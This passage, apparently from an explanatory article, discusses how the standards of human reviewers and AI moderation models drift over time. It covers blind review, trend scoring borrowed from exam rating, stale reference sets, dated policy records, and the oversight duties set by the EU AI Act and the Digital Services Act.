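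The calculation assumes that the reviewers' own standard stays fixed. If they still see the model's answers on the other cases and gradually come to see its line as normal, as in the last version of the illustration, the line keeps rising, by 0.1 points a round instead of 0.17. It therefore matters who does the blind reviews. Suppose a separate team handles that quarter, never sees the model's answers and keeps its own line at 60. Even if all the other reviewers eventually agree fully with the model, its line stops at 62, because the blind labels then pull it down by a quarter of 2 points, which cancels the half-point push.

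Because cases are assigned to blind review at random, the company can also measure how often reviewers copy the model's suggestions. For example, if the model suggests "restrict" and reviewers restrict 20 percent of such cases blind and 68 percent when they can see the suggestion, they are copying it in 60 percent of the cases where they see it, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Blind review, in which reviewers answer before seeing the model's suggestion, is slower and loses the model's help where it is right. Showing reviewers the suggestion after their first answer recovers some of that help. Blind reviewers may still share a bias of their own, and if the whole team's standard has shifted since last year, their labels will have shifted too.

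### Rescoring old essays

Examiners have dealt with that problem for decades. If this year's pupils get lower marks for their essays, either the essays are worse or the markers have become stricter. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), a report on an American graduate admissions exam, uses the term "rater drift" for changes in how raters interpret and apply the established criteria.

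To separate the two explanations, testing organisations give some of last year's essays to this year's raters, a method known as trend scoring. Suppose last year's essays averaged 3.4 from last year's raters, and this year's essays average 3.2. If this year's raters give last year's essays an average of 3.3, stricter marking explains 0.1 of the fall and weaker essays explain the rest.

The comparison can be badly misleading if the organisation chooses the old essays carelessly. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which the new score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever the old score was. The raters behave identically whichever essays are chosen, but the change in the average depends on the choice. If half the essays originally got a 1 and half a 2, the average stays the same. If 90 out of 100 originally got a 2, the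 average falls by 0.4 and the raters seem to have become stricter. If 80 out of 100 originally got a 1, it rises by 0.3 and they seem to have become more lenient.

A review team could easily make the same mistake. If a manager mixes 200 old borderline cases back into the queue, all originally restricted, and reviewers contradict their old labels a quarter of the time, as people in the relabelling experiments did, 50 cases will change to "allow". The manager may conclude that the team has become more lenient. If all 200 cases had originally been allowed, she might instead conclude that it had become stricter.

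The remedy is to compare today's second opinions with second opinions given at the time. If a second reviewer last year allowed 50 of those 200 restricted cases and today's reviewers allow 70, the rise from 25 to 35 percent is larger than chance would usually produce, so the standard has probably become more permissive. Donoghue and Sgammato tested both approaches on simulated scores, with samples of 50 to 1,000 papers, and found that only the comparison with earlier second opinions worked. A company that wants to make this comparison next year has to start collecting second opinions now, which means paying for two reviews of some cases.

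The old cases should carry no date, so that reviewers treat them as ordinary work, and should be old enough for reviewers to have forgotten them. In most of the language-technology papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, annotators saw repeated items within a single session, when they may have remembered their answers. Two studies that varied the gap found that people became less consistent as it grew; one used intervals of a week, two weeks and a month. Some disagreement with a year-old label is therefore ordinary inconsistency.

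A change that all reviewers make together can be more informative. If reviewers agreed last year and now agree on a different answer, their shared standard may have moved. Abercrombie and colleagues expected this pattern to be rare and usually caused by chance or by many people answering at random. They named broad changes in public values, such as the one after the #MeToo movement, as a possible exception. In a review team, a new auditor or a redesigned screen might also cause this pattern.

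### How much exam raters drift

Researchers have also measured drift in test scoring over several years. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research published in a scholarly journal in 2019. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Overall, drift changed pupils' final scores by less than one point, according to the study's estimate, on tests whose scales covered 432 to 582 points.

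That is less than a quarter of one percent of the scale, which is good evidence that a large programme can keep its standard nearly steady. It is less reassuring for review queues, because a pupil's final score combines many answers, so strictness on one quality and leniency on another can cancel out. The man with the padlock gets a single decision, and a shift of a few points in the line can reverse it. Measurement Inc. was also describing its own study, and its summary doesn't show how far the raters would have drifted without the programme's quality controls.

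### Reference sets and how they go stale

A reference set has agreed answers, so it can reveal a shift that reviewers, auditors and the model all share. It works only if it contains enough cases near the line. When the line moves from 60 to 63, only cases that score between 60 and 63 get a different answer. If the set has 500 cases spread evenly from 0 to 100, 15 of them change and agreement falls from 100 to 97 percent, which a manager might ignore. If the same number of cases is spread evenly from 50 to 70, 75 change and agreement falls to 85 percent.

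A reference set becomes less useful over time, sometimes while the scores on it still look fine. For example, users start asking about smart locks when the set covers only padlocks. Engineers accidentally train on some of the cases, or keep adjusting a prompt until the model passes, so the model does better on the set than on real traffic. Deliberate policy changes also make some of the agreed answers wrong.

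Replacing old cases, the usual repair for an ageing set, can do more damage than the ageing. Suppose staff replace 5 percent of the cases every month and take the new answers from current reviewers. After a year, 54 percent of the original cases remain. If the reviewers' line has moved to 63, nearly half the answers now follow the new line and can't be used to detect the drift. A safer method is to keep an original core that nobody trains on or edits, add new cases in dated batches, and have people who don't work in the queue agree on the answers. When the policy changes, staff can record a new answer beside the old one so that they can still measure movement from either version.

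Companies have an advantage over exam boards because engineers can keep an old model and run it again, while nobody can bring back the raters of two years ago with their old standards intact. Engineers can send this month's requests to both the current model and the one from two years ago and compare the answers. Where the answers differ, the trained policy has moved, and this works even on subjects that no reference set covers. People still have to judge which model was right, and they should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which is newer.

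### A dated record of changes

When a company finds that its line has moved, it needs to know whether anyone intended the change. It can check this easily if it keeps a dated copy of every version of the policy, with a reason for each change. If the line on break-ins rose in March and the record shows no earlier decision about break-ins, the movement is probably drift. Each label should also include the policy version the reviewer was using, because engineers may otherwise train a model on a mixture of two rules.

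Staff should record and date changes to the review process as well as to the written policy. A different screen layout, a new instruction to an AI judge or a new rule for filling the queue can each change what counts as a violation in practice. Informal guidance is harder to capture. A team may agree in a meeting on how to read the word "mainly", and that change will be missing from the record unless somebody writes it down.

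Staff can also run the reference set before and after every edit. Ten clarifications that each raise the line by 0.3 points will probably all pass, because nobody would notice such a small change, but together they move the line from 60 to 63. The company should therefore compare the current line with last month's and also with the last one that someone deliberately approved, however old it is.

### What the AI Act requires

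The EU's AI Act addresses both feedback loops and automation bias, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. It requires their developers to prevent or minimize the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs may shape the data it later receives, and to address any loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists these loops among the causes of distribution shift, in which a model starts to receive data unlike its training data.

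A suggestion that a reviewer copies into a training label seems to fit the description. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that trains a new version offline each month, because the company could argue that each version has finished learning by the time it goes on sale.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of automation bias, and to disregard or reverse the system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias. The experiments support that objection. When annotators learned that the suggested tags came from AI, most kept accepting them at much the same rate.

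The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The check doesn't have to be blind, so both people may start from the system's answer.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements weren't ready.

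| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | only after significant changes to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Most of the queues relevant here would still fall outside the rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists exam marking, emergency calls and asylum claims, but not content moderation or general AI assistants. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), an analysis of the European Commission's draft guidance, reports that the draft excludes general content recommender systems from that entry, along with general-purpose AI that has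 sufficient safeguards against such use.

An assistant sold for sorting job applications would be covered. Software that uses AI to monitor and score the reviewers probably would be too, because the list includes systems for evaluating workers' performance. A company could therefore have stricter legal duties for the software that scores its reviewers than for the model that learns from their decisions.

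### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Unlike the AI Act's duties, the right to complain under the Digital Services Act already applies. Under the rules reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, users have at least six months to object to a decision, and the platform must reverse a wrong one without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be fully automated.

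That doesn't necessarily mean a person reads each complaint. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, argues that the wording leaves room for staff to supervise the process at a higher level. If platforms work that way, an "overturned on appeal" label may mean that one model reversed another's decision, and engineers who train on it would be wrong to treat it as a human correction.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years, or about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take roughly 2,400 eight-hour shifts a day. That is expensive but possible with the cost spread across all the platforms in the EU.

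The Act also requires platforms to publish figures at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains. They also send a statement of reasons for each restriction to a public database. The eight large platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined sent about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, some late. X typically sent its statements 31 days after the decision, and TikTok nearly 18 days after.

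Those statements give the grounds for a decision and the kind of action, but they don't include the post or allow anyone to trace it. Outside researchers can count removals for hate speech and see the number rise, but they can't sample the posts to judge whether the platform's standard changed or people posted more hate speech. For exams, trend scoring makes that kind of distinction possible. A platform could meet all of these reporting duties while its standard drifted.

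Independent settlement bodies see some of the content. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions at five of them, involving more than a dozen platforms. Their staff don't work in the platforms' queues, so they are less likely to have absorbed the platforms' habits. But the bodies' results also depend on who complains. The complaint rules apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they generally don't cover an AI assistant's refusal in a private chat.

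### The Oversight Board's new research

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, may provide more direct evidence. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on 1 October 2026, it announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. It asked for public comments on how systems based on language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how they should send cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit these systems. The Board has not yet published any findings.

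The research will draw on the Oversight Board's early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. When Meta announced the system in March, the Board welcomed its potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers from disturbing material, but also called for independent oversight of the change and enough data to judge the system's performance. If its access includes individual posts, the Board could ask for the same random sample to be run through the old and new processes, and for experienced people to judge the differences blind. Even a short summary of the results, broken down by rule and language, would reveal more about what Meta treats as a violation than the removal counts that platforms now publish.
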